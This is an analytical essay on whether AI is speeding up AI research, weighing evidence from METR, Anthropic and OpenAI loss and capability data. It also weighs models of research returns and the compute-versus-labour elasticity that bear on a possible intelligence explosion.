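The middle step affects the answer most. Its equal weights are a convenient assumption, and small changes to them change the result a great deal. If labour had a weight of one third and compute two thirds, the speed-up would have to be cubed, so labour would need to rise 8- to 27-fold even before the last step. With a weight of 0.55 for labour, the range is about 3.5- to 7-fold.

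Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, which fits her tenfold estimate. Such reports are weak support, because people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. Kwa's formulas, applied to the 45-fold rise in code per engineer, gave an uplift of 3.7- to 12-fold, so tenfold is near the top of that range. The estimate also risks being circular. If the index exaggerates how much progress has sped up, squaring the speed-up enlarges the error. A speed-up of 1.5 in methods, for example, would need only 2.25 times the labour.

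### The extra compute for experiments

Cotra's squaring depends on experiment compute having kept to its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that it did. If AI lets researchers produce many more ideas worth testing, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for the tests. He uses weights from a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

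software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose that AI multiplies research labour by *K* and that Anthropic multiplies research compute by the same factor. Software progress is then also multiplied by *K*, because the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1. Measured in logarithms, 55% of that rise comes from labour and 45% from compute. If the two together explain METR's 80%, AI would account for 44% of the acceleration and research compute for 36%.

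The same assumption lowers Cotra's estimate. To improve methods 2 to 3 times as fast, labour has to rise 2- to 3-fold if research compute rises with it, or 4- to 9-fold if it doesn't. Both ranges are higher if new ideas are getting harder to find. Most of the gap between estimates that AI has sped researchers up tenfold and estimates that it has sped them up threefold comes from how much research compute has grown, which outsiders can't see.

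METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but this does not rebut Tadepalli's argument, which is about experiment compute. A company could expand its experiment compute while keeping training compute on trend.

But an incentive is not evidence that Anthropic acted on it. New chips take time to arrive, and any chips it moves to research have to come from final training runs or from serving customers. Under Greenblatt's weights, if labour had risen tenfold while research compute only doubled relative to its old trend, labour would account for 80% of their combined effect. For Tadepalli's figure of less than half to be right, Anthropic's research compute must have grown nearly as much as its researchers' output.

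Public spending figures do not settle this. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures fit a steady fourfold rise each year, faster than OpenAI's threefold rise, but steady growth in an input cannot explain why progress sped up. Tadepalli's explanation requires research compute to have grown faster than before, perhaps because it took a bigger share of the total, and total spending does not reveal that share.

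The share of the speedup that is due to AI also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for predicting what happens when chips run short, because on his figures nearly half of the joint effect would not have happened without extra chips.

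### Late adoption as an explanation

Some of the acceleration may have nothing to do with AI helping researchers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, points out that the pace of progress on the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index had already roughly doubled once, in mid-to-late 2024, when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. When nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately, OpenAI's models showed this speed-up and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025.

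Nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the 2025 speed-up may be the same change in training, made later at a different company. If AI had added a second doubling on top of the first, the leading models should by now be improving at about four times the original rate, but each company has doubled its pace only once.

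This account is simple, and readers can check it. It fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, because a comparison that includes OpenAI starts from a pace that had already risen. It also fits METR's belief that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. METR, which saw more evidence than it can disclose, still thinks AI is the main reason the pace remains high, but readers can't check its reasons because they are redacted.

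Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that evidence of faster progress is relevant to an intelligence explosion even if AI contributed little to the speed-up. The loop in which AI improves AI research can be strong because each gain in capability adds a lot of research labour, or because each unit of research produces a lot of capability. If progress doubled without much extra labour from AI, research must have become more productive, which also strengthens the loop. The exception is if hiring or experiment compute also sped up significantly, in which case neither part of the loop need be stronger than people thought. Tadepalli's argument, if correct, is an example of this exception.

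Davidson concludes that the doubling is evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute growth also speeds up. He thinks it is still compatible with milder views, in which scarce compute limits the acceleration later, when progress is several times faster than today. He now considers it more likely that progress will accelerate after full automation, but thinks it could still go either way.

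Progress could have doubled, mostly because of AI, while the loop was still too weak to keep accelerating by itself. By the earlier estimate, with a return to research of 1, each ECI point would have to add about 15% to research effort for the loop to sustain its own acceleration. METR's recent trend line rises 29 points a year on dprkay's reading. If a point on Anthropic's version of the index is worth about the same, a tenfold rise in labour over 29 points is only about 8% per point. The effect on total research effort would be smaller, because labour is only part of it. However, the 8% is an average, so the recent effect may be stronger.

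### OpenAI's falling loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on 22 November, two and a half weeks after METR's assessment, partly to support shared limits on training. The figures cover an earlier stage of development than the assessment did. They show the loss on OpenAI's own code for 13 base models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning.

In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the correct token rose by about 2% a year on the old trend and about 17% a year on the new one.

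A speed-up is surprising here. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the compute and data used in training, each further cut in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. With compute growing steadily, the curve should flatten. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining still produces gains, after many people had suspected that it no longer did.

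The factor of seven is much less certain than the speed-up itself. The steep line depends on the few models OpenAI has released since February, and the fit leaves out an internal model that appears on the chart. METR has since widened its estimate to between 4 and 10 times, depending on how one draws the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

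The ratio is also large partly because the old rate was so low. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by about 0.08, a drop that takes more than three and a half years on the old trend line. That suggests the base models between GPT-4 and 2026 lowered the loss only a little further. OpenAI's pretraining may have stalled, in which case almost any recovery would produce a large ratio.

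Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), uses this to build an explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and this was common knowledge in the industry. Around March 2026, where the line bends, the company finished a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, fixing the pretraining problems let the company apply a backlog of ordinary human research and make better use of its compute. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, long enough for another full-scale training run.

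The backlog would make the apparent speedup much smaller. At the new slope, the loss would fall by about 0.12 in the nine months from February to November. If that fall reflects two stalled years of progress as well as those nine months, the average pace is about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the old rate rather than seven times it. This is a rough estimate, and gw does not claim to know that the backlog is the cause. But gw is right that it should be the default explanation, since it assumes only a delay that people already knew about.

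There may have been both a backlog and help from AI. OpenAI's agents were doing far more work by the summer than at the start of the year, and they may have helped the company clear its backlog sooner. But they can hardly explain the bend if the research behind Spud began two years earlier, before such agents existed.

### Anthropic's loss, and the missing bend in capability

If AI had begun to transform pretraining everywhere, other companies' loss curves should have bent at about the same time as OpenAI's. The first chance to check came on 4 December, when Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic's loss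 kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That difference would be expected if a delay specific to OpenAI explains much of the sharp bend in its curve.

The levels of the two curves can't be compared, because the companies measured loss on different text and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 2 for the word. If one model splits the word into two tokens and the other splits it into four, their losses per token are 1 and 0.5, even though neither model is better.

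Capability scores show no change to match the sharp improvement in OpenAI's loss. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's version of it, the METR Capability Index, departs from its trend in early 2026. This is a deeper puzzle, because better prediction ought to make a model more capable.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an answer on 5 December, in a research note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. A model's test score depends both on how well its base model predicts text and on how well it uses extra output tokens, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning. The indices let models use as many output tokens as they need, so index scores reflect both abilities, whereas loss measures only text prediction.

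The note proposes that the balance between lower loss and longer reasoning has shifted at OpenAI over time. For a period after 2024, loss may have hardly moved while scores rose because models learned to reason at length. Loss may then have fallen quickly while longer reasoning brought fewer new gains. Scores could have risen in a fairly straight line across both periods. Kaplan describes the first half of this pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the Epoch index and almost no change in loss.

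If the note is right, OpenAI's loss data are poor evidence that AI *capability* sped up in 2026, because they would show instead that one source of progress took over from another. The same concern applies less strongly to the capability scores, because better use of extra tokens could make the index rise faster while base models improved at their usual pace. The note is still a hypothesis, and a delay between better base models and better test scores might explain the mismatch just as well.

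The timing of the two companies' speed-ups is not strong evidence that they had a common cause. Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster around October 2025, and OpenAI's loss began falling faster around February 2026, four months later. These are different measurements, and each speed-up has a plausible explanation specific to that company. A common cause is still possible, since coding agents were improving through the whole period.

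### What would tell the explanations apart

Most of the explanations make different predictions, so some of them should fail within a year or so.

| Explanation | What should follow if it is correct |
|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research more and more | Anthropic's scores keep accelerating, even while research compute grows at its old rate |
| Anthropic expanded its research compute | The pace of progress follows the amount of research compute |
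| Anthropic adopted reasoning training late | The new pace holds steady and does not rise again |
| Mythos gained mainly from its size | The pace falls back once later models stay the same size |
| OpenAI cleared a backlog | Its loss soon falls more slowly again |

Company records could give an answer sooner. Tadepalli's dispute with METR depends on how much compute Anthropic's researchers had each month, starting well before October 2025. Anthropic has said that how compute is allocated is one of three things AI companies should measure for the public, and it has released a snapshot of its own allocation. A monthly series could show whether growth sped up, which a single snapshot cannot do.

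Measuring methods directly would also help. A company can train a small model with its recipe from 2024 and again with its recipe from 2026, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Repeating this with recipes from every few months in between would show when methods began to improve faster, without relying on nearly saturated benchmarks. The test would also need some larger runs, because small runs would not reveal the benefit of methods that help only at large scale. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them.

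Finding out when each method was developed would test the backlog explanation. If most of the improvements in Spud date from 2024 and early 2025, people deserve nearly all the credit for the bend in OpenAI's loss. Outside testers could check whether the bend was unique to OpenAI by measuring every company's base models on the same unpublished text, using loss per character instead of loss per token.

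The effect of AI on research labour will be harder to measure, because few developers are now willing to work without it. A company could instead give some teams more chips for experiments while all teams keep the same AI tools. It would then learn how much of the recent speed-up extra chips alone could have produced.

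## Whether new ideas become too hard to find

If Anthropic's models really are improving twice as fast as before, its researchers are also using up good ideas faster. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work, and faster research may only bring the harder ones sooner. Many doubts about an intelligence explosion rest on this reasoning. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that ideas get harder to find, but people disagree about whether the difficulty grows faster than AI's ability to overcome it.

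### Research effort in the wider economy

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb made the standard case in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that steady progress took more and more researchers in fields as different as farming and computer chips.

Their broadest example is the whole US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment) grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15% a year, according to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), who reanalysed the data in *Estimating Idea Production*. Over that period, productivity rose about 2.5-fold and research effort nearly 30-fold.

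The return to research (growth in results divided by growth in effort) is therefore 1.41 ÷ 5.15, or about 0.27. If AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of chips and the return were that low, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take more than six times as long as the one before.

The evidence behind the 0.27 is weaker than it looks. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that it is very hard to separate the effects of extra researchers and rising difficulty. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of figures are worth about three independent measurements for this purpose. They could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom's team measured it, had no effect on productivity. Other critics have argued that the result for computer chips depends heavily on whose research one counts. It would be strange if research did nothing for productivity, so the pattern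 is probably real, but the exact number is unreliable.

### How much harder is too hard

Rising difficulty does not by itself prevent an explosion, as an example from Forethought shows. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The dividing line is a return to research of 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last.

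Erdil and colleagues estimated the return in five areas of software:

| Area | Growth in efficiency | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
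| Linear programming, used in planning | doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Stockfish, the chess program | 55% a year, 2013–2024 | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but those four rest on very little data. For each, Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers in the field. For chess, they had 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength and a daily record of the tests its developers ran. Chess gave the lowest estimate, though its range still includes 1.

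The chess case also shows that simple division can mislead. This method, which gave 0.27 for the US economy, gives 2.4 for Stockfish, almost three times the better estimate. It is reliable only when effort and efficiency both grow steadily, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. The return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use for language models also comes from simple division. If that return were too high by the same factor, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to add about 45% to research effort, rather than 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. But the two methods agree almost exactly in computer vision, so an error that large isn't especially likely.

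Forethought gives most weight to computer vision, because it is closest to today's AI, and mentions preliminary work by Epoch AI with estimates at least as high for language models. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. These figures are evidence for an explosion. They may be too high, because researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, and measuring research effort by counting authors means attributing all of the resulting progress to people. They may also be too low, because they measure only efficiency and leave out new methods that let AI do things it couldn't do before, which Forethought thinks have mattered more.

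An estimate near 1 is therefore weak evidence about whether progress would speed up or slow down. Over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, the last doubling would take twice as long as the first if the return were 0.9, but only a little over half as long if it were 1.1. These outcomes are very different, and none of the ranges for AI is narrow enough to distinguish between them. The return could also change over the course of those doublings.

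Progress might still be fast at first even if the return is clearly below 1. Forethought considers a return of 0.7 in a world where automated research has already cut the time for the first doubling of efficiency to a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, yet efficiency still rises about 30-fold within a year before progress slows.

### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

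Ramez Naam, a futurist known for his early forecasts about solar power and batteries, thinks the loop is nowhere near strong enough. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His argument runs like this:

1. AI is already superhuman, but only at narrow tasks.
2. Real research is harder than benchmarks and forecasts suggest.
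3. Impressive figures for AI's output turn into much smaller gains in progress.
4. There are no signs that AI progress is accelerating.
5. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping up even the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI too.
6. So the loop is too weak to sustain itself, let alone run away.

The third step fits the record at Anthropic, where engineers added 45 times as much code a day as in 2024 and models improved about twice as fast. The fifth offers another explanation of the agents' activity, because it shows how AI can do a great deal of useful research without speeding up progress. If improvements become twice as hard to find in a year, and AI doubles what researchers get done, the next model arrives no sooner than it would have before. Cotra uses the same mechanism to argue for a tenfold uplift, but she starts from the premise that progress has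 sped up, so she concludes that AI must be contributing even more than the speed-up suggests.

The fourth step has held up least well. Naam published his essay on 27 September, and less than six weeks later METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, but it is now hard to maintain that there is no sign of one. OpenAI's falling pretraining loss is weaker evidence against him, since the company may only have been clearing a backlog. One doubling doesn't show a *runaway* acceleration, however, because that would require the pace to keep rising.

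The factor of 5 to 10 depends on how much AI adds to research. Naam bases his chart of the loop's strength on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop needs each improvement to set off at least one more. His factor means that each improvement now sets off only 0.1 to 0.2 of another. The earlier calculations for this model gave 0.56 using Anthropic staff's own estimate of their uplift, and 0.24 using a more cautious figure. By those estimates, the loop would have to be about two to four times stronger.

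The November data can support either view. Suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive over a year in which its scores rose 29 points, and the return to research is 1. The loop then needs to be about twice as strong if only researchers' work matters, and four times as strong if their work accounts for half of research effort. If AI made them only three times as productive, the factors are four and eight, close to Naam's range.

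So Naam's conclusion that the loop is still too weak holds, though he may be wrong about the margin of safety. A gap of two could close quickly if each point of capability adds more to research than the last, as Cunningham and colleagues think it does. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

### Picking the low apples

The estimates so far treat research effort as one quantity, so that enough AI work can stand in for human work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. They compare research to an apple tree that people and a robot are picking together. The robot is cheap and fast, but it can't reach the high apples. If λ is the share of apples within its reach, the share left on the tree is

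λ·e^(−*hH* − *aA*) + (1 − λ)·e^(−*hH*)

where *H* and *A* are spending on people and on the robot, and *h* and *a* are the rates at which they find apples. The robot's work appears only in the first term, so no amount of it brings down the high apples.

For example, suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 60 of them. For every $1,000 spent, the robot picks half of the remaining apples within its reach. People can reach every apple, but picking half of those that remain costs $10,000 each time. After $3,000, the robot has left about 48 apples, and people would have needed more than $10,000 to do as well. But the robot can never pick the 40 apples beyond its reach, so people working alone would overtake it after about $13,000.

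In this model, a new AI system gives research a one-time jump, after which progress returns to its old rate until a more capable system arrives. Running the same system again does not help much. Cunningham and Shetty judged that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-optimized program by about as much as a professional could in a week to a month, but that a second run would add far less.

They draw much of their evidence from the public contest to train a small language model, in which entrants have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One human idea, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and several companies have since used it to train very large models. The AI contributions they describe saved about 1% each, for example by replacing slow code with faster library functions. In a similar experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about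 700 changes over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had missed all of these changes, though he didn't consider any of them groundbreaking.

This evidence is from the spring, and AI has improved since then. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Fable 5.1 was about twice as likely as the older GPT-5 to keep improving late into an attempt. Terence Tao had likened AI tools in mathematics to "jumping machines" that clear the lowest walls but leave no partial progress for others to build on. By November, AI had solved some of the hardest problems in the subject. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was hardly a single jump, since it took months of guided work.

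The model allows the robot to grow taller. Suppose it grows by a centimetre for every ten apples it eats. If the next centimetre of the tree holds more than ten apples, the robot keeps growing without human help, but if it holds fewer, growth slows to a stop until people pick enough of the high apples to feed it. In this model, whether AI progress sustains itself depends on how many improvements lie just beyond AI's present reach, and nobody has counted them.

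Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out several things that could change its result. It assumes that AI doesn't speed up human researchers, though in practice it does. It also assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy problems for AI, but a new training method usually needs a lot of tuning, which agents do well. These two omissions make the model too pessimistic about AI, while ignoring the cost of experiments makes it too optimistic. Still, the model exposes a weakness in estimates of the return to research, which come from decades of mostly human work. If AI gets stuck where people would not, a return of 1.4 for human researchers is weak evidence of what AI would achieve alone.

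### Chollet's argument from the history of science

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, argued more broadly in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in tools, books and institutions. People have been improving this system for centuries, and each improvement helps them make the next, so recursive self-improvement is nothing new. Yet it has not led to explosive growth in scientific progress. By his reckoning, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He expects AI to become part of this process without fundamentally changing it.

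He attributes the steady pace to bottlenecks. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he grants that recursive self-improvement is real, but says it typically doesn't explode because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. A small example comes from Anthropic, where coding got faster and human review of the code soon became the slow step.

Yudkowsky answered him point by point in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He replied to the claim that such systems improve only linearly by noting that world GDP has grown exponentially. That is true, but it doesn't support an explosion, because the number of workers and researchers grew too, and an explosion requires growth to *speed up* without more of either.

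His reply about bottlenecks is better. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who use ordinary computers, and guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. Even with that severe bottleneck, a year's progress would take about a week. The figure of 50 is only a guess, but Chollet's argument works only if the true number is close to 1, and the history of science gives no reason to think it is. Scientists improved their tools and institutions while their brains stayed much the same, whereas AI research could also improve the researcher.

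Yudkowsky accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, though he blames this largely on bureaucracy. Chollet also argued that scientists need longer training as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky replied that every new person has to start from scratch because people can't copy knowledge from one brain to another. An AI system can copy what another has learned, so if longer training is part of the reason ideas get harder to find, that part need not apply to AI.

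### Ideas that people would not have found

The opposing argument is that how hard ideas are to find depends on who is looking. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass the knowledge of the board game Go that people had built up over many generations, starting from only the rules and playing against itself. MIRI argues that this refutes the idea that the limits of human ability show the limits of what a mind can do. Go is an unusually easy case, because a computer can play millions of games and immediately determine who won. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case, because specialists had worked on the problem for years and the construction that AI found was new to them.

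Whether AI research offers similar surprises depends on how the good ideas are distributed. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, contrasts two extremes. If good ideas are scattered at random, intelligence doesn't help, because the only way to find one is to test as many ideas as possible. If they follow a hidden pattern, a better mind can learn the pattern and go straight to the promising ones. AI research must have some pattern, since experienced researchers choose better experiments than beginners. Nobody knows how much more of that pattern there is for AI to learn.

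The contest to train a small language model is one way to test whether AI can find the harder ideas. If it can, it should start to produce methods like Muon, which save far more than 1% and which other companies then adopt in large models. A company could also run the same agent several times on code that the agent has already improved. If the gains shrink towards nothing, that would support Cunningham and Shetty. Continued gains would suggest that the agent is finding new ideas as well as fixing flaws that people left in the code.

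The most direct evidence would be that research yields more per dollar as AI takes over more of the work. To measure this, companies would have to record how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows and how much they spend on researchers, agents and experiments. Efficiency gains alone would not be enough, because a company that triples its spending on agents should expect to find more ideas even if few are left.

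## Whether AI research runs short of compute for experiments

Even if plenty of good ideas remain, researchers have to train models to find out which ones work, and that takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. How much this would slow research depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments.

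### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The total comes from documents OpenAI showed investors that September, so it includes a forecast for the last three months of the year.

More recent figures come from two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. Final training runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share is very uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model that could have cost from $5 million to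 $51 million.

The rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for generating artificial training data and for training models that the companies never released. Even so, testing ideas clearly takes far more compute than people expect when they picture AI development as one enormous training run.

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for research and expects it to matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026 its researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had many more chips. That month the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute used for one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if compute were in short supply. The shift doesn't show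 how valuable those experiments were, since any company would rather run less useful experiments than leave expensive chips idle.

### How easily labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute. If a company minimising its costs then uses 2% more labour per unit of compute, σ is 2. When σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bus drivers and buses. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

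The standard formula, with equal weights on labour and compute, is

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute. If compute stays fixed while labour grows, research effort rises by these factors:

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
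| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

If σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double research effort. But that limit rises very steeply as σ approaches 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83 (a ρ of −0.2). Unlimited AI labour would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit a year's work into twelve days. If σ is 0.9, the limit is 512-fold. So research could become far faster than it is now even if labour and compute are complements.

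Cotra estimated that Anthropic's methods were improving at 2 to 3 times the old pace. If σ were 0.5, with equal weights, no amount of extra labour could have achieved that while experiment compute kept to its old trend. This suggests that either σ is higher or, as Tadepalli suspects, Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute than the old trend would have.

For an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, the dividing line is a σ of 1, as Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show for the case where AI can do all the research:

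- Above 1, labour can eventually stand in for compute, and an explosion requires only that the return to research be above 1.
- At exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight in the formula, so the return has to be higher.
- Below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing. Progress can explode only if each discovery makes the next ones so much easier that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

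The middle case is already a serious obstacle. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research of between 1.2 and 1.9, which come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. Under standard assumptions, that share is also compute's weight, which leaves labour a weight of one third. Multiplying the estimates by one third lowers them to between 0.4 and 0.6, far too low for acceleration to sustain itself.

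There could still be a large jump at the start. Chan and colleagues expect that one company could run millions of AI researchers, which might increase its workforce ten-thousandfold. If labour's weight were one third, research effort would rise about 22-fold, or less if researchers duplicated each other's work. Progress would be much faster for a while and then slow down.

### One set of data, two answers

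Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are substitutes. On this measure, σ was 2.58, well above 1.

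They then replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run, because a useful test of an idea for a frontier model may have to be nearly as large as the model itself, and frontier models have grown enormously. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

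The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose, for example, that the price of compute falls to a tenth, salaries double, and frontier training runs become 100 times larger. A company responds by buying 100 times as much research compute and employing three times as many people. Its compute bill rises tenfold and its payroll sixfold.

If we measure compute in raw terms, the company shifted its spending towards the input that got cheaper, which is how substitutes behave. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs ten times as much as before, while an employee costs only twice as much. If we count experiments instead, the company spent relatively more on the input whose price rose faster, as happens with complements, because it couldn't do without the experiments. The example implies a σ of about 1.2 on the first measure and 0.7 on the second.

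Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. They also had to fill in much of the pay data from job advertisements and salary websites.

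Each version has some support. The data behind the raw measure are better. But if raw compute were all that mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, yet doing so reversed it. History is evidence against a low σ for raw compute. Compute per researcher has grown many times over, so if the two were strong complements, companies would have run short of people long ago and extra chips would have stopped helping. This argument is much weaker against a low σ in the frontier version, because the number of frontier-sized experiments per researcher has not grown in the same way.

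The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments must grow along with frontier models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that only more data can settle the question.

### Experiments on experiments

Ho and Whitfill think that more theory and more analysis of messy historical data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments on AI research itself. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how many useful improvements each group finds. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well as those with large ones, compute would be a weak constraint. They would also take methods that work in small training runs and test them in larger and larger ones. A third set of experiments would separate the gains due to better training data from those due to better algorithms. If most of the progress came from data, they would think an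 explosion less likely.

They don't expect these experiments to end the argument. Testing whether a method works at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper tests. A company could vary the amount of AI labour on a project instead of the number of people, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would be easy to run but hard to learn much from, because managers can't guess precisely enough to distinguish between values of σ. If researchers and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. The differences become obvious only when labour rises tenfold or more, so the test with AI labour is much more promising.

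Company accounts could also help show whether research labour and compute are complements or substitutes. As AI makes labour cheaper, its share of research spending should fall if they are complements and rise if they are substitutes, counting both people's pay and the cost of running agents as labour. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. That looks more like substitution, but the agents started from a tiny share of spending, and the figure doesn't measure how fast spending on experiments or salaries grew.

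### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A shortage of chips could also hold back progress by making new methods less useful once researchers have found them. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions produced that gain, but they could not find most of it at small scale.

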